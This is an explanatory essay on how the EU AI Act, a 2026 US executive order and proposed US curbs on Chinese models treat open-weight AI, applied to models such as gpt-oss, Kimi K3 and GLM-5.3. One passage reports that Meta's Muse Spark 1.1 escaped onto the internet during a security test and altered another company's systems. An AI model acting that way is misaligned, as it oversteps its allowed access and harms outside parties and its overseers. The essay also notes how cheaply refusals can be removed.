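The Arc Institute chose for itself which viruses to leave out of Evo 2, and Z.ai decided how long to hold back GLM-5.3. Governments have now begun to write rules about which open models need outside scrutiny. They can't observe a model's danger directly, so they rely on features that are easier to check. The EU's AI Act uses a model's licence and the computing power used to train it. American officials have used a model's hacking ability, its developer's nationality and its openness.

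### What the EU asks of an open model

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token. The main training of the larger Olmo 3 model therefore took about

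6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or twelve times the threshold.

Developers of open models are exempt from some of the duties if they meet two conditions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's guide *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. The training data and code can stay private, so these conditions are close to the G7's "Open Weights AI" tier and much easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

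In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on how it interprets these conditions. They aren't legally binding, but they will guide its enforcement. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. A developer may require credit, insist that modified versions carry the same terms, and verify users' identities for safety reasons. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that a licence may reasonably restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The Open Source Initiative does not allow such restrictions.

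The developer must not charge for the model either, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

### Which duties fall away

The exemption covers only models without "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most powerful models. The table combines Slaughter and May's list of duties with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

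| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation of training and testing, for regulators | Falls away | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Falls away | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Falls away | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
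| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluate the model, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | Does not apply | Applies |

The European Commission's *Recital 104*, in the law's preamble, explains that the two copyright-related duties remain because a developer can publish a model under an open licence without revealing much about its training data or whether the use of that data respected copyright. The policy must cover rights holders who have opted out of having their work used. The summary must follow an official template and, unlike Olmo 3's published data, doesn't let a novelist search for her book.

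Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could start fining developers on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Orrick notes, which is two and a half years after DeepSeek-R1's release.

### Putting gpt-oss and Kimi K3 through the test

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began. The Apache 2.0 licence grants all four freedoms, OpenAI charges nothing for the weights, and its model card describes the architecture and how to use the model. The exemption therefore depends on whether gpt-oss poses systemic risk. The law presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

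OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so the total could have been at most

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

No developer keeps its chips at full speed throughout training, so the model probably used much less computing than the Act's threshold. OpenAI still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but it can skip the technical documentation. It chose to run worst-case tests in biology and hacking, which the computing threshold would not have required.

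Kimi K3's licence disqualifies it from the European exemption because hosts above a certain revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Commission's example of a forbidden threshold concerns users, not revenue, but the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also rules out compulsory commercial licences for certain uses. Moonshot would therefore have to give European regulators full documentation regardless of how much computing power it had used, even though the revenue clause has no bearing on how dangerous K3 is.

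GLM-5.3 is a harder case, because Z.ai's licence requires only the very largest hosts to pass a security review. The Commission could accept this as a reasonable safety term or reject it as a size threshold. If it rejected the clause, Z.ai would lose an exemption it could have kept by using the plain MIT licence.

### What computing power misses

Under Recital 104, open models lose the exemption if they pose systemic risk, because an open licence is not a good enough reason to excuse a very powerful model from the rules. Training compute is a convenient way to identify such models, since more of it generally produces a more capable model and developers can estimate the total before training starts. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations also spares most small developers, since reaching it would cost about $14 million on H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, at $2 per chip-hour.

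But computing power is a poor guide to what a model has learned to do. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 through later training alone. Training Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb, nearly twice as many as Olmo 3, but the Commission's definition of a general-purpose model seems to exclude it because it generates DNA sequences instead of language. Stable Diffusion, the model with the clearest record of harm, was probably too small to reach even the lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

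People who modify a model can also become responsible for it under the Act. According to CADE, the guideline is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. AI Singapore's further training of Alibaba's Qwen used far less, so the rule would not cover it, which seems right for a project that improves a model's Tamil or Thai. But removing a model's refusals also takes very little computing power, so the rule would not cover someone who does that either.

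The Commission can change the thresholds as technology improves, and it could fill some of these gaps by using its power to designate smaller models. But officials need evidence of what a model can do before they designate it, and for an open-weight model they may get that evidence only after the weights are public.

### Does the Act reward openness in name only?

In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the EU AI Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model. The law assumes that an open release is transparent if the developer publishes the weights and information about architecture and usage, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* shows. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests otherwise, since DeepSeek disclosed less about its risks and training data than Writer, which keeps its weights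 private.

The exemption removes duties even where the weights are least informative. Regulators would learn more about how OpenAI trained and tested gpt-oss from technical documentation than from a copy of the model.

A defender of the Act can reply that calling a model open doesn't earn the exemption. Meta long promoted its Llama models as open source, but they fail the licence test because very large companies need Meta's permission to use them. The Act also still requires exempt models to provide a summary of their training data, because the weights don't reveal it. And the public loses less from the exemption than it might seem, since the waived technical documentation would otherwise go to regulators on request, and the other waived information to business customers.

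The reply works better for groups like Ai2, which publishes far more than the Act requires and could put the money for paperwork to better use, than for OpenAI or Alibaba, which can easily afford the documentation. The EU could distinguish between them by making the exemption conditional on releasing the training code and a full description of the data, as the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Ai2's Olmo 3 would then keep its exemption, while OpenAI's gpt-oss would lose it.

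### The United States moves from monitoring to encouragement

American policy also began by favoring open models, but there was no comparable law. On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered the year before. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. In *NTIA Report Recognizes Role of Open-Source AI* (2024), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the conclusion that open models play an important role.

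The Biden administration went further on closed models. In January 2025 it introduced export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, but excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out the odd result that a company might need permission to send private weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish the same weights online. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

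The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shifted US policy from cautiously tolerating open models to encouraging them. It treated American open models as a source of influence abroad, and Özcan and colleagues note that the US government sees the most advanced ones as having geostrategic value. The 2024 report had examined whether open weights were dangerous enough to restrict. By 2025 officials also worried that other countries would build on Chinese models if American ones weren't available.

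### The order of June 2026

AI models' hacking ability changed the discussion. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House prepared Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

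Developers can volunteer such a model for government review for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as power grid operators, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise requiring a licence to publish or release a model, and it does not mention open weights.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that important developers might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details of many models on government computers would also give attackers a valuable target.

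Ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying that the government had requested the limit. The company received approval for a broad launch around 8 July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what can happen to a developer that displeases the government. OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree to the request, whether or not the government meant the earlier restrictions as a threat.

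### An exemption nobody can read

The White House finished the details in August but did not publish them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that the reviews would not apply to open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering models from American companies, while others read it as covering Chinese models too. The difference may matter little in practice, because the scheme is voluntary and a Chinese developer is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA.

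The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. The large companies had seen it, but the government had largely left developers of open models out of the preview, so these developers can't check the terms of any exemption they may have.

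### For and against the exemption

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to excuse them from safety reviews. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy says it makes no sense for that to excuse Meta from testing whether the new model would do the same.

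Reviewing an open model's safeguards before release can inform the decision to publish, even though users can later remove those safeguards. If testers find that the model is dangerous without its refusals, its developer can still keep the weights private, but after publication it is too late. A review before release is therefore worth more for an open model than for a closed one, which a company can withdraw. MacCarthy answers people who call reviews of open models pointless by saying that users can sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards too. This answer is weak, since a company can close an abuser's account and repair its model.

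Supporters of an exemption worry that reviews would harm competition. Brookings argues that rules which penalise open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open models. A start-up also has fewer lawyers and government contacts than OpenAI to help it through a review. If open models are about four months behind the frontier, a 30-day review would lengthen an American developer's lag by roughly a quarter, while Chinese rivals could publish at once.

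Open models may also need less attention if closed models with the same abilities have already gone through review. That could justify a quick review, but it doesn't require a general exemption. The order already limits reviews to models that pass the NSA's threshold for hacking ability, so the exemption makes a difference only for open models that pass it.

### Who wants to restrict Chinese models

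While the US government was exempting open models from its reviews, officials were considering much harsher treatment for Chinese ones. The options included putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to a foreign firm, and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Seven senators asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise these models and compared them to the Huawei equipment that the US has spent billions of dollars removing from its networks. DIGIT reports that the president had raised the possibility of sanctions.

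These proposals mix several worries. Some officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, while others fear hidden flaws, censorship, hacking or a loss of American influence. A ban based on nationality doesn't distinguish between these worries. It would treat a small translation model from Alibaba the same as GLM-5.3, but would not cover a model from France or Texas that was as dangerous as GLM-5.3.

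According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the chip makers, cloud companies and others behind the industry letter oppose broad restrictions, although the letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary from a law and economics blog, argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. It also rejects the claim by OpenAI's Dean Ball that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, saying this misunderstands how markets create value. It adds that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

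The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members build products on both open and closed models, set out its own proposals in August. *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (BSA, 2026) asks the government to publish guidance on checking where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, and to keep its own purchasing neutral. It also proposes that responsibility depend on how an organisation uses a system, not on how the developer released the model. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the group argued on 2 December that benefits such as lower costs reach companies in every sector.

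Its members have a financial interest in cheap models, but the guidance on tampering would be useful even to a company that distrusts Chinese developers. The principle about responsibility is less complete. It works when a bank deploys a model carelessly, but not when the police can't find the criminal who used one, which is when the developer's decision to publish matters most.

### What a ban could reach

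An American restriction can bind American companies and anyone who needs to do business with them. The table shows how this applies to the main proposals and measures already in use.

| Measure | Whom it could affect | What it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies that supply Moonshot with American technology | Copies of K3's weights |
| Financial sanctions | Americans who pay or make contracts with Moonshot | Foreign hosts that don't need American banks |
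| Liability for hosts | American cloud companies and model-sharing sites | Hosts abroad and private copies |
| Limits on government purchases | Agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
| Export controls on American weights | American developers, before they publish | Chinese models, and American weights already online |

Sharma doubts that a complete ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchases. For example, the defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

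MacCarthy thinks the government could enforce a ban on dangerous models through the companies that host them. People usually download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. He accepts that some people would break a ban, as they break gun laws, but says it would push dangerous models out of ordinary use.

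How well this works would depend heavily on a model's size. Most American businesses can't run K3 themselves, so they would lose it if the large hosts dropped it. Anyone who has downloaded a model that fits on a laptop can keep running it without a host. If a law had required it, Hugging Face could have blocked the new copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that replaced Runway's, but it couldn't have blocked copies on foreign sites.

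Moonshot's licence would make K3 easier to restrict than most Chinese models, because it requires large hosts to sign a contract, which sanctions could forbid. Hosts of DeepSeek-R1 need no contract. Sanctions would therefore most affect a developer that tries to earn money from its hosts, whether or not its model is more dangerous.

A ban on Chinese models would mostly affect people it isn't aimed at. Law-abiding companies and security teams like Hugging Face's would give up the models, while a ransomware gang abroad would keep its copy. MacCarthy proposes that the US cooperate with China on narrow technical dangers, as the two countries already do against child abuse networks. He argues that the US would have more to bargain with if it required every model, open or closed, to meet its safety rules before entering the American market.

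According to a Just Security article, controls on American model weights would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the central advantage of open access while doing little about misuse in the United States. Another Just Security article predicts that shutting down American open models would lead the rest of the world to use Chinese ones.

The United States exerts influence abroad more through diplomacy than through control over model weights. Sharma recounts that in 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysians could still download DeepSeek's weights afterwards.

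### China wants openness and control

China can stop its developers from publishing weights before anybody copies them, which gives it much more power over open-weight models than Washington has. So far it has mostly encouraged their release. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech called for security, controllability and measures against loss of control, although some observers took it as full support for open weights. The phrase about openness goes back to a national plan from 2017, before large language models existed, and under China's rules on generative AI the state must give development and security equal weight.

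Open releases benefit China by putting its technology into products around the world, undercutting the high prices of American developers, and possibly bringing customers to its cloud companies. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve all their users.

Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will close its models once dissidents start using them. Reaching many people in China requires platforms that verify identities and monitor what users write, and the strongest models need expensive hardware. China already has detailed rules for AI services offered to its public, so it can control most domestic use without controlling the weights. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for Beijing to close its models.

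In August Webster could point to a joint British and American assessment that Chinese models were still significantly behind in hacking. Eight days after his article appeared, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which narrowed the gap. The Chinese government proposed its new export controls in October. The timing fits Webster's explanation, but Beijing may also have wanted to protect valuable technology from foreign competitors.

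### The same models under different rules

The table applies the European and American criteria to five open releases. "Caught" means the model would face extra duties or scrutiny if the criterion applied to open models. The NSA's threshold is secret, so the last column is a guess based on published tests.

| Release | Main concern | EU licence test | EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Ban on Chinese models | US hacking threshold |
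|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults | Unclear | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Evo 2 | Design of viruses | Outside the definition | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| gpt-oss-120b | Biological weapons | Not caught | Probably not caught | Not caught | Probably not caught |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Possibly caught |
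| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Unclear | Unclear | Caught | Probably caught |

No criterion clearly covers Stable Diffusion, although it has done far more documented harm than the other four. The EU's ban on nudification systems applies to this kind of abuse because it is defined by the harm rather than by how powerful the model is. Such a ban suits harms that lawmakers have already seen, but it would work poorly against a biological attack, because the first case could be a catastrophe.

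Measured ability is the criterion most closely related to danger, and it would pick out GLM-5.3 for a reason related to risk. But the American tests cover only hacking, so a model could be very good at biology and still fall below the threshold. Because the tests are classified, outside researchers can't check whether they measure the right skills.

A score also applies only to the version of a model that testers received, which is why CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contained no warning of GLM-5.3. Testers could retrain an open model before approving it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but this takes time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and the American framework allows 30 days for a review.
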